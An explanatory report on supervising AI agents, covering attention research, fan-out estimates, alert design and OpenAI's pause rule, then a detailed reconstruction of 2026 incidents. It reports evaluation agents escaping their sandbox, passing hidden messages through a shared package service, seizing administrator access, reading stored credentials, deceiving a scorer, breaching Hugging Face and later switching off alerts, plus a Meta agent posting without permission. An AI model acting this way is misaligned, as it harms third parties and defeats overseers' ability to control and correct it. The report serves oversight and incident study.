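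Time was a better sign of whether participants had caught an error. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed one. Some who missed errors had run additional checks, but the checks were too general to expose the problem, or they misread the result. Knowledge of the work also helped. Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers resolved 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. On this evidence, the payments company should favor knowledge of invoices over experience with agents when it chooses a supervisor.

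Showing reviewers everything an agent did does not ensure that they catch its errors. In one of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who checked a computer-use agent's work with a long display of its steps and summaries missed small errors that had a large effect on the result.

### Attention fades, and so does knowledge of the work

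In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. In the classic experiment on vigilance, or sustained attention, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped two steps instead of one. He reported in 1948 that they missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show this decline.

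Mackworth's observers had a signal to find every few minutes. A supervisor who gets three alerts a day has far less to hold their attention, so it makes little sense to have them watch a screen all day. Software should do the monitoring and alert the supervisor when it detects something.

A visible failure may restore attention, but perhaps only briefly. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a task whose checks had failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. The pattern fits what one person told the researchers in an earlier interview: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The short-lived effect still needs a larger test, because across the whole study participants did about as well on hidden errors before a visible failure (39%)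 as after one (40%).

Someone who rarely does the work also understands the situation less well when the system fails. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris had participants solve navigation problems with an expert system at one of five levels of automation, from none to full. When the system failed, people who had used full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked by hand. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as the manual group but understood them less. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to people watching passively instead of working through the problem.

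The time people take to resume control also varies widely. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control from an automated car travelling at 70 miles an hour. With no emergency, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

Agents make it harder for a supervisor to maintain an accurate understanding of the work. Richard and colleagues point out that when agents delegate to other agents, activity speeds up and failures have consequences sooner. At the payments company, a supervisor who hasn't checked an invoice by hand for a year may not remember which suppliers legitimately use two accounts. The company could have supervisors process a few invoices themselves each week, which would take some time but keep that knowledge fresh.

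### The fan-out formula

Research on robots offers a way to estimate how many agents one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with neglect time, which is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. They compare it with interaction effort, roughly the time each intervention takes. The number of robots a person can operate effectively is the fan-out:

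fan-out = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

If an agent can be left alone for 30 minutes and each intervention takes three minutes, the fan-out is 30/3 + 1 = 11. While one agent works for 30 minutes, the supervisor can attend to ten others for three minutes each before the first needs attention again.

This schedule has no slack, and it works only if the agents need help one after another. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, describe delays that the simple formula omits. A robot may wait while the operator helps another, or because the operator hasn't noticed its problem. The operator also needs time to decide which robot to help next.

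The table shows how much the first of these delays matters in a standard queueing model. The averages are still 30 and three minutes, but individual times vary at random (the model assumes exponential distributions).

| Agents | Share of the supervisor's time in use | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 0.6 minutes |
| 5 | 44% | 1.4 minutes |
| 8 | 66% | 3.3 minutes |
| 11 | 84% | 6.4 minutes |

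With 11 agents, an agent waits 6.4 minutes on average and then needs three minutes of the supervisor's time, for a total of 9.4 minutes. In the payments example, only nine minutes remained when the alert arrived. With an average wait, the supervisor would have finished too late, even with 16% of the day free.

The formula treats the agents' problems as independent, but agents that share a model, a login service or a data source can all go wrong for the same reason, and simultaneous failures are worse. Suppose someone corrupts the supplier file that all 11 agents use, and every agent queues a bad payment that leaves in ten minutes. At three minutes each, the supervisor can hold three payments before the other eight go out, and would need half an hour to get to the last agent.

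The formula also needs a different neglect time for agents that can do harm. A simple robot that meets an obstacle stops and waits, so ignoring it only wastes time, but an agent that is refused access may look for another way in. If an agent could do permanent damage nine minutes after going wrong, the company should use nine minutes in the formula instead of 30, which reduces the fan-out from 11 to 4.

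Interaction time is just as easy to get wrong, because most of it is thinking, which nobody can observe directly. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead measure how many robots a person keeps active and for how long, then use the equation to calculate the interaction effort. The result still depends on how carefully people work. With a neglect time of 30 minutes, fan-out would be about six if each interaction took 5.8 minutes, the time programmers spent when they missed a hidden error, and less than four if it took 10.8 minutes, the time they spent when they resolved one. Those times cover whole programming tasks, so the numbers don't transfer directly, but a company that times hasty reviews will assign each supervisor too many agents.

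Olsen and Goodrich add that interaction effort rises with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember the state of each one. They suggest adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. A company adding agents this way would have to measure performance by how many planted errors the supervisor catches, since the number of invoices processed would probably keep rising long after the supervisor stopped checking them properly.

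Studies of real supervision have not yet produced a better number. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gave their agents relatively small tasks, so watching in real time was optional and reviewing the finished work was fairly easy. Twelve of the developers worked at the same technology company.

One supervisor can cover the payments company's 200 agents only because almost all of them need no attention on a given day. About three alerts a day remain after the second reviewer, and at three minutes each they take nine minutes to handle. One supervisor can't keep up when many alerts arrive together, so the company should plan for its busiest 15 minutes as well as its average day.

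### Fewer alerts, with someone responsible for each

IChemE defines an alarm as an indication of a problem that requires action by the operator. HPOG adds that the operator must have enough time to act. Many alerts about agents would fail these tests. If nobody needs to do anything about a refused request, it belongs in a log or a weekly review. If a payment leaves in 20 seconds, an operator has too little time to stop it, so software has to hold it.

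The remaining alerts need a few priority levels, and most of them should be low. ISA-18.2 suggests roughly 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high. The payments company could base its levels on when the harm becomes permanent:

- High: within the hour. The alert pages a named supervisor.
- Medium: later the same day. The alert joins a list that the supervisor works through in order of deadline.
- Low: no fixed deadline. Someone looks at it during the next working day.

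Grouping related alerts reduces the number further. If an expired password causes 200 agents to fail, the supervisor should get one alert that lists all 200. The forty €450 payments to one account also belong in a single alert. But a group can hide an unrelated problem that starts at the same time, so the software should open a separate alert when a case doesn't share the suspected cause. Each grouped alert should also show how many cases it contains and the earliest deadline among them.

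Reducing alerts can leave operators less aware of what the system is doing. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that meeting EEMUA 191 may mean cutting alarms by a factor of ten, and that organisations struggle to do so while keeping operators aware of the state of the plant. The payments company can limit this loss of awareness by leaving the removed alerts visible on the dashboard as ordinary events, without a sound or a page.

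Each high-priority alert also needs someone with the authority to act on it. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight requires explicit assignment, training and a place in the organisation. OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face attack includes deciding who may pause or terminate activity, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. It makes sense to require less approval for stopping than for restarting. For example, the accounts supervisor could hold any payment without a second person's approval, but releasing one after a high-priority alert would take two people.

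The company also has to decide in advance what happens if that person is in a meeting. For the alert at 10:06, the software could page a second supervisor if the first hasn't decided by 10:08, and hold the payment by itself if neither has decided by 10:10. The hold takes 30 seconds, so it would be in place more than four minutes before the release. The timer should run until someone makes a decision. If opening the alert stopped it, a supervisor could open the alert, take a phone call and let the payment go through.

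### OpenAI's rule: pause unless someone clears the alert

OpenAI's most severe alerts, such as those for violating a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Under a rule from August 2026, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. In many other organisations, suspicious activity continues until somebody shows that it is harmful.

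| What the responders do | What happens to the activity |
|---|---|
| Show that the alert is false | It continues |
| Confirm the problem | They can end the experiment |
| Fail to reach a conclusion within 30 minutes | OpenAI expects them to pause it |
| Don't respond | Under the August plan, software terminates the evaluation after a short time |

The rule matters most in the third case, because it lets an overloaded responder who has read half the evidence stop an agent without first proving that it is dangerous. Uncertainty is itself a reason to pause, which is the safer default when there is a lot of evidence and little time to read it.

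The fourth case was still a plan in August, when OpenAI said it was working on the infrastructure and gave no exact time limit. In October it described a safeguard, also unfinished, that would pause activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. That version is better because it would cover a responder who acknowledges the page but never reaches a decision, and because a paused run is easier to resume if the alert turns out to be false. Until one of these safeguards works, the rule depends on people answering their pages and following it.

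It also depends on what counts as a false positive. The responders who let the run continue in June 2026 had correctly traced the port sweep to an evaluation, but the activity was real. A team that dismisses an alert as false because it knows the cause could make the same decision under the new rule. OpenAI is developing a framework that sets out which behaviours require escalation, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. That should make this mistake less likely.

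### The cost of pausing too often

The obvious objection is that most alerts are false, so a company that pauses whenever it is unsure will keep interrupting good work. Whether that is worth it depends on the share of alerts that are true. If p is the probability that an alert is true, L the loss that a pause would prevent, and C the cost of a needless pause, then pausing is worthwhile when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

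About one in 13 of the alerts that pass the payments company's second reviewer is true. Each true alert comes with 12 false ones, so a pause that saves €18,400 is worthwhile as long as a needless pause costs less than about €1,530. A short hold costs less than that. Without the second reviewer, only one alert in 1,100 is true and the limit falls to about €17, so stopping an agent for half a day would be hard to justify.

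The objection therefore holds for a company that pauses on raw alerts, but it is much weaker when a second reviewer filters them first. It also depends on how much the company pauses, since holding one payment is far less disruptive than stopping 200 agents. OpenAI's case is harder to judge from outside. Interrupting a large training or evaluation run can leave expensive computers idle, but it may also prevent a break-in at another company, and OpenAI hasn't published how many of its severe alerts are false.

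The second half of the objection is that frequent pauses teach staff to dismiss alerts, and Longford suggests this is a real danger. A supervisor who has seen 12 false alerts for every true one will expect the next to be false. OpenAI's rule may add to the temptation to dismiss it, because declaring an alert false is the quickest way to avoid a pause. Automatic termination wouldn't help, since it applies only when nobody responds.

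A company can make careless dismissal harder by asking for evidence that a colleague can check, such as "Supplier confirmed the new account by phone at 10:08" rather than "looks fine". Someone else should review a sample of dismissed alerts each week, and whoever maintains the detector should correct the rules that caused the most false pauses.

The company can also plant test alerts that contain real signs of fraud, count how many the supervisors dismiss, and tell them the result. This feedback may help. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 28% of hidden errors in the first three tasks, then 51% after seeing how their solutions had performed. Practice may account for some of the improvement, because the study had no comparison group that went without feedback.

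## How long detection took in the agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI published enough timestamps for the July attack on Hugging Face to show where each delay arose. The agents involved were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but they used Artifactory, a service that supplied their software packages, to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

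At 04:38 on 11 July, an agent first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face production server. OpenAI's next alert came more than eight days later, but its staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks before the breach. The table follows OpenAI's published timeline, with times in UTC.

| When | Signal or event | What OpenAI did | Time from the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team sees an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Did not stop the activity | About 45 days before |
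| 27 June | A security tool reports a port sweep | Let the run continue | About 14 days before |
| 5 July | An alert follows an Artifactory outage | Took Artifactory offline and rebuilt it | 5 days before |
| 7 July | No new signal | Resumed cybersecurity evaluations | 3 to 4 days before |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents regain internet access | Received no alert | 3 days before |
| 11 July, 04:38 | The breach begins | Received no alert | – |
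| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool reports unusual calls to identity services | Investigated, and began stopping runs at 17:37 | 8 days after |
| 20 July | Investigators link the activity to Hugging Face | Blocked the evaluation and removed the agents' accounts | 9 days after |

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, says OpenAI took a week to learn of the breach. That is correct counting from the end of the attack on 13 July, but the delay was nine days from when the attack began.

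OpenAI didn't stop the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but the investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, could not establish why so many ended then.

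### Four kinds of delay

Faster alerts help only when slow alerts caused the delay. In this incident, some of the agents' activity had no suitable monitor, and other activity triggered no alert from the tools that were running. At other times, people received a signal but misunderstood it, or knew about the activity and let it continue.

The missing monitor was the one that reads an agent's chain of thought. OpenAI explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had focused this monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs because it considered them the riskiest work. Wider coverage takes a lot of computing. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models.

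The message board had first appeared in training runs in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company monitored "many" of its frontier training runs before the incident, but does not say whether these runs were among them. If they were, either the monitors missed the message board or no one acted on what they detected.

On 27 June, OpenAI's security tools raised an alert without reading any chain of thought. The company's timeline includes no alert between 5 and 19 July, although the agents left signs that a tool could have detected. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. On the night of 9 July, network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then got out by another route. Arora had argued that monitoring should treat this kind of sequence as a warning.

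Most of the harm from misunderstanding came after the alert of 5 July. Responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other evidence that agents had taken over Artifactory. They handled this thoroughly as a security flaw, removing the shared credentials, blocking the routes they knew about, and reporting the vulnerability to the software's developer the next day. The rebuild also wiped the message board, but only as a side effect.

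According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. But the responders of 27 June had already traced activity to that board, and another team had seen an agent using it in May. The people handling the incident closed the holes they could see, but the agents found new ones and were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

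Agents obtained administrator access to Artifactory on the evening of 26 June. On 27 June, the responders already knew that the agents were using Artifactory both to exchange messages and to move through the network, so the problem was the decision to let the run continue. Two days after the alert, the agents gained a lasting ability to run their own code on Artifactory.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts both the May observation and the June alert among the signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's technical report concedes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post of the same day says "should have".

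### Which delays a faster alert would have cured

| Period | Main problem | Length | Would a faster alert have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May to 27 June | Staff saw the behaviour but it continued | A month | No |
| 27 June to 5 July | Staff let the run continue after an alert | 8 days | No |
| 5 to 7 July | Leaders did not understand what the agents were doing | 2 days | It could have limited the damage to Artifactory, but not corrected the misunderstanding |
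| 8 to 11 July | No chain-of-thought monitor and no security alert | 76 hours | Yes, and even a slow one would have done |
| 11 to 19 July | The same | 8 days | Yes, by limiting the damage |
| 19 July, 12:03 to 17:37 | Slow response | 5 hours 34 minutes | No, the response had to be faster |

Alert speed hardly mattered before the breach, which came 76 hours after the agents regained internet access. An alert that took two days would still have left more than a day to stop them. OpenAI needed some alert in that time, and someone who would act on it.

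During the breach, the agents went from running code on a single component of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI's next alert took about 15 times as long, and it concerned a new intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Nothing at that point connected it with Hugging Face.

The late discovery also left OpenAI exposed to another intrusion. On 19 July, agents in a separate run found access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to Artifactory. If anyone had discovered the earlier intrusion by then, they could have removed that material.

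On the same day, a slow response to an alert gave agents time to extend their access. At 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, they were reading stored secrets. They read 956, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. At 15:59 they gained full control of an underlying machine. Responders began stopping runs at 17:37. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule would have required a pause by about 12:33 if the alert was severe enough to page responders.

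Stopping the agents took much longer than giving the first order to stop. In the early hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created. By 23 July they reported that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family, but on 29 July they shut down another version they had since found. A company that records only the time of the first stop order will underestimate how long its agents kept running.

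### OpenAI's replay of the incident

OpenAI later ran the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* also reports.

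It isn't clear which escape the replay measured from. Thirty hours before the breach was 22:38 on 9 July, and OpenAI's technical report describes an agent escaping its sandbox and reaching the internet that night. But the report also describes agents on the public internet at 00:06 on 8 July, almost two days earlier. If the replay measured from the later escape, the 30-minute figure doesn't include that time.

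The difference affects what the alert could have prevented. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as believing that responders could have interrupted the activity well before the models could access external services. But by 08:30 on 9 July, agents had already run code in a customer's application on Modal, a cloud provider. An alert before then would have had to come more than 44 hours before the Hugging Face breach. "More than 30 hours" could include 44, but the published accounts of the replay don't give the clock times needed to check. Under either reading, responders would have had plenty of time to act before the Hugging Face breach.

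### What a company's own replay can prove

The replay shows that the agents' behaviour left evidence in the records and that the new monitors can detect it. Without the replay, an outsider could suspect that chain-of-thought monitors would have found nothing in July even if OpenAI had been running them. OpenAI can also repeat the test whenever it updates the monitors, to check that they haven't become worse at catching this behaviour.

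The replay is much weaker evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI already knew what to look for. For its review of past runs, the company used its investigation's findings to improve its monitor's recall (the share of real cases it catches) for the types of behaviour in this incident. Its published accounts don't establish how much of that tuning went into the system used for the replay.

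The payments company could fool itself in the same way. If it wrote a rule about changed account numbers after losing the €18,400 and then replayed that payment, the rule would catch it, but the forty payments of €450 to one account could still go through.

The size of the July attack also made it easier to detect than one agent acting alone. Suppose a poor monitor has a 1% chance of flagging each agent on the message board, and that these chances are independent. With 1,200 agents, the chance of at least one alert is:

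1 − 0.99¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 99.999%

With a single agent, the chance of detection is 1%. OpenAI's monitors are probably much better than this, because the replay produced an alert within half an hour, before many agents are likely to have escaped. But an attack by hundreds of agents can't show how often the monitors would miss an agent acting alone.

Replaying harmful runs also does not measure false alarms. The evaluations that began on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents, according to Wijk and colleagues. If there were 20,000 agents and the monitors wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, staff would have had 20 false alerts to clear alongside the true one. Replay results also hold only if the monitor stays on, and agents at OpenAI switched off alerts in October 2026.

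The recorded agents were also unusually candid. OpenAI found them "highly explicit" in their chains of thought about trying to deceive the evaluation's automated scorer. Later models may reveal less. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as taking "very seriously" a decrease in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what the model reveals. OpenAI thinks that if future models showed similar declines, it would soon have much less confidence in its current systems' ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

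Outsiders have not filled these gaps. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not include checking OpenAI's own claims in its scope. METR and Redwood Research separately reviewed the monitoring system, but only as it stood on or before 21 July, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

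### Fifteen minutes in September, two hours at Meta

A live incident is better evidence than a replay, because nobody can tune the monitor to it beforehand. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a DNS configuration error to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way.

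After agents regained internet access on 8 July, eleven and a half days passed before OpenAI received an alert. An alert as fast as the one in September would have given its staff time to act. If they had failed to clear it within 30 minutes, they should have paused the activity about 45 minutes after the escape. In July, the agents had been online for more than 32 hours before they ran code in the application on Modal.

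OpenAI paused its frontier reinforcement learning for 11 days after the September incident and resumed it on 1 October. The press accounts don't give the time of the stop, so the 18 minutes cover only the time until human review began. The agent may have been online for considerably longer.

This is also one case, reported by the company whose system succeeded. The 15-minute figure doesn't account for escapes that the monitors may have missed altogether. A connection from a sealed environment to the internet is about as clear a warning as a monitor can get, and an agent misusing a tool it is allowed to use would be harder to detect.

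The only published time for Meta's March 2026 incident is the two hours that company and user data were exposed. According to The Information, which saw an internal incident report, an engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer on a company forum without the engineer's permission. The colleague followed the agent's advice, which exposed the data to employees who weren't authorised to see it.

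The exposure lasted two hours, so alert latency and response time together took at most two hours. The benefit of a faster alert depends on how that time was split. It could have prevented nearly all the exposure if nobody noticed for 115 minutes, but would have made almost no difference if somebody noticed after five minutes and needed the other 115 to restore the right permissions.

A monitor that read only the agent's tool calls might not have helped in either case. It would have shown a message posted to a forum, but a person made the change that exposed the data. The problem was more likely to show up in the access records of the systems holding the data.

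### The cases side by side

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed attacks by their models on real systems during pre-release testing. Axios gives no detection times, so the comparison omits these attacks. The July events have three rows because the agents attacked three sets of systems and OpenAI detected each attack in a different way.

| Case | Start | First signal | Alert | Human action | Stop |
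|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of Artifactory | 26 June, 20:15 | Message board and internet access seen in late May | 27 June, then 5 July | Let the run continue on 27 June; opened a security incident on 5 July | Artifactory offline on 5 July |
| Breach of Hugging Face | 11 July, 04:38 | The same signals in May and June | None at OpenAI for the breach itself | OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July | Attack wound down on 12 and 13 July |
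| Renewed intrusion into OpenAI's systems | 13 July | No earlier signal reported | 19 July, 12:03 | Investigated the same day | Began stopping runs on 19 July at 17:37 |
| OpenAI training run, September | When the model reached the internet | No separate time given | Within 15 minutes | Review began 3 minutes later | Paused training; no time given |
| Meta, March | When the data became visible | No time given | No time given | No time given | After 2 hours |

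The Artifactory case shows why a company shouldn't judge its monitoring by alert latency alone. The first alert came at most 28 hours after agents obtained administrator access, far sooner than the alert for the renewed intrusion in July. But the agents kept their access for nine days because the run continued after the alert. The September case has the shortest published alert time but no published stop time, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has also become faster at stopping agents after an alert.

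### Time to disclosure is a different measure

Manifold Security, a security vendor, reports that agent incidents take a median of 70 days to become public. This figure doesn't measure how long detection took. A company might detect an incident in a minute and then spend ten weeks repairing systems, notifying those affected and consulting lawyers before publishing, or it might take two months to notice the incident and publish the next day.

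OpenAI took nine days to connect the Hugging Face attack with its own agents, but only one more day to first disclose its role. The breach began on 11 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident had affected OpenAI's own data. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

OpenAI did not disclose its internal team's late-May observation until its reports of 26 August, three months later. The delay for this incident is therefore five days, ten days or about 92 days, depending on which disclosure and start date an analyst uses.

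Reporting laws may not cover incidents caused by models that aren't yet on the market. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, this duty begins when a model goes on the market, and the model that did most of the damage in July was an internal prototype. Even when the duty applies, it can't make a company notice an incident sooner.

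Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants a law requiring companies to publish agent traces that show what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Outsiders could use those traces to date the start of an incident. To measure how long detection took, they would also need the company's records of when its alerts fired and who opened them.

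## Outages that disable the monitor together with the agent

The slow detections of 2026 mostly happened because monitors covered too little or because people didn't act on what they saw. A monitor can also go down, and if it depends on the same network or login service as the agents, it may do so just as the agents go wrong.

Suppose the payments company runs its agents, monitor and dashboard in one data centre. At 10:04 a network fault there cuts the monitor off from the payment log and stops the payment system's replies from reaching the agents. An agent that gets no reply can't tell whether its payment joined the queue, so it queues the payment again. The supervisor receives no alert, and at 10:15 both payments go to the bank.

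The argument against this arrangement has three steps:

1. A monitor matters most during an incident, because that is when someone has to act on its alerts.
2. Incidents often begin in components that many systems share, such as a network, a login service or an automatic software update.
3. A monitor that depends on those components will therefore tend to fail during incidents, and its average availability overstates how often it will be working when someone needs it.

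A common-cause failure is an event that disables two or more components meant to back each other up. In *Common Cause Failures*, the reliability researcher Marvin Rausand divides the cause into a root cause, which explains why a component failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why the others failed with it. In the payments example, the root cause is the network fault and the coupling factor is the shared data centre. According to Rausand, looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities between components, such as the same software, maintenance staff, procedures or location.

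### Forty-one seconds or two hours

Suppose the agent platform and the monitor are each faulty for 10 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If their faults are independent, the expected overlap is:

10 × 10 / 8,760 = 0.0114 hours, or about 41 seconds a year

That would hardly be worth worrying about. The beta-factor model, the simplest model of common-cause failure, adds one number, β, which is the share of each component's faults that come from a shared cause. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, the model assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group at once. If q is the fraction of the year for which each component is faulty, the fraction for which both are faulty is approximately:

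βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If a fifth of the faults are shared, β is 0.2. Shared faults take both components down for two hours a year. Each component also has eight hours of its own faults, which overlap by chance for 8 × 8 / 8,760 hours, or 26 seconds. Both are therefore down together for two hours and 26 seconds a year, about 175 times the figure for independent faults.

| Share of faults with a shared cause (β) | Both faulty, per year | Monitor works during this share of the platform's faults |
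|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 seconds | 99.9% |
| 1% | 7 minutes | 98.9% |
| 5% | 31 minutes | 94.9% |
| 20% | 2 hours | 80% |
| 50% | 5 hours | 50% |

In every row the monitor works for 99.9% of the year, so a supplier could truthfully advertise the same availability in all five cases. The company would learn more by asking how often the monitor works during outages of the agent platform.

Making the monitor more reliable does little to reduce the overlap. If engineers halved the downtime from its own faults from eight hours to four, the yearly overlap would fall by 13 seconds. A second copy of the monitor on the same platform wouldn't remove the two shared hours, because in this model the shared cause disables both copies.

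The value of one fifth is only an illustration. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, engineers estimate β for hardware with a checklist, which gives roughly 1% to 10% for sensors. β can be much higher for software, because identical programs that receive the same bad input usually fail in the same way. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the model to software in digital control systems for this reason. Many real events also disable only some of the components, so the assumption that everything fails at once is too strict for them. But leaving out shared causes is a worse error, and Zio (2025) warns that it leads to a "gross underestimation of risk".

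### The 2003 blackout: a backup that took over the fault

On 14 August 2003, a blackout left 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had lost its control-room alarms earlier that afternoon. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reconstructs how the alarms failed.

At 14:14 the alarm software stalled while processing an alarm. It kept running but finished nothing, and new data piled up. At 14:41 the server that hosted it failed, and all its programs moved automatically to a backup server. The alarm software was still stalled after the move, and the backup server failed 13 minutes later.

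FirstEnergy's primary and backup machines shared the alarm program and the state it was in. The backup took over as designed, but the alarm program was still stalled.

Nothing alerted the operators to the loss of their alarms. The computer staff were paged automatically after both server failures but didn't tell the control room. At 15:08 the staff restarted the main server, and its diagnostics showed every expected process running. The alarms were still frozen, but the staff didn't check with the operators. Three high-voltage lines failed between 15:05 and 15:41. An operator first told the computer staff about the alarm problem at 15:42, 88 minutes after it began.

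Throughout this time, most of FirstEnergy's system was still collecting valid data, but operators would have had to search many screens for it by hand. For part of the afternoon, those screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling while the pens drew the last valid reading as a flat line, but there is no sign that anyone noticed. A neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, saw a line trip from its own end and phoned FirstEnergy. The operator dismissed the correct report as inaccurate or irrelevant because it conflicted with his own tools, which were broken.

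The blackout supports only part of the argument about shared components. The main server and its backup shared a fault, but the three power lines failed because they touched overgrown trees, which had nothing to do with the alarm software. The alarm system and the lines failed together by coincidence, which was more likely because the alarm fault lasted so long that there was more time for an unrelated problem to occur.

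The software wasn't solely to blame. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, the council that then set reliability standards for the North American grid, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and points to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* reports that investigators blamed FirstEnergy and the regional grid operator for failing to detect the emerging problems.

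### Datadog: three clouds and one update

Companies rely on Datadog's monitoring service to alert them when their systems fail. In 2023 the service ran in five regions on three cloud providers. The regions had no network connections to each other and no shared control system, and Datadog's engineers introduced changes one region at a time. A fault in one region or cloud should therefore have stayed there.

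On 8 March 2023, all five of Datadog's regions failed within the same hour. Lê-Quôc (2023), in *2023-03-08 Incident*, traces the failure to a security update for systemd, a program that manages basic services on Linux machines. The update restarted the part of systemd that handles networking, which then deleted the network routes for Datadog's containers (isolated packages of software that share a machine). As a result, about 60% of Datadog's machines lost their network connections, according to *The World Blew Up But We're All Okay*, a talk by Datadog engineers Bernaille and de Vesine.

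The shared component was the operating system image that Datadog installed on its machines in every cloud. The image still had an old automatic update channel switched on, which bypassed the region-by-region process. By default, the operating system applied these updates between 06:00 and 07:00 UTC, so machines with no connection to each other installed the same update at nearly the same time. In Rausand's terms, the coupling factors were the same software and the same update schedule.

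Testing would probably not have revealed the problem. A new or freshly rebooted machine starts systemd's networking before the container software adds its routes, so there are none to delete. The fault appeared only when the update reached a machine that was already running.

Customers couldn't open their Datadog dashboards, and their alerts stopped. Datadog declared its first major service operational at 16:44, more than ten hours after the outage began, and the rest the next morning. A customer that used the same operating system, container networking and update schedule could have lost its own machines in the same hour and received no alert from Datadog.

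Datadog had installed the same fault on all three clouds, so using several gave no protection against it. But the repair differed by cloud. Amazon's cloud automatically replaced the disconnected machines, which destroyed any data on their local disks. On Google's and Microsoft's clouds, the machines stayed up without a connection, and a restart fixed them.

Datadog's own staff received an alert within three minutes of the first faulty update. Bernaille and de Vesine explain that the company mostly monitors itself with its own product, but uses completely separate infrastructure for a few basic checks that its services are running. Those checks alerted the first responder but didn't show what had caused the failure. Responders needed about five hours to identify the update as the trigger, partly because the outage had impaired the detailed monitoring they would normally have used.

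### AWS, October 2025: suppliers of suppliers

According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the outage of 20 October 2025 began at 06:48 UTC, when the domain name system (DNS) record for DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region lost all its network addresses. Programs use that record to find DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

AWS had three copies of the program that updates these records, each in a separate group of data centres. One copy ran unusually slowly and replaced a newer set of addresses with an old one. Another copy was clearing out old sets at the time, and it deleted the old set that was now in use. The three copies were independent in almost every way, but they all wrote to the same record. The fault came from an interaction between two copies, so a single copy could not have caused it.

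Servers already running in the region stayed healthy, but until 08:25 UTC many customers had trouble signing in to the console they use to control them. An agent on one of those servers could have kept working while the person responsible for it was locked out.

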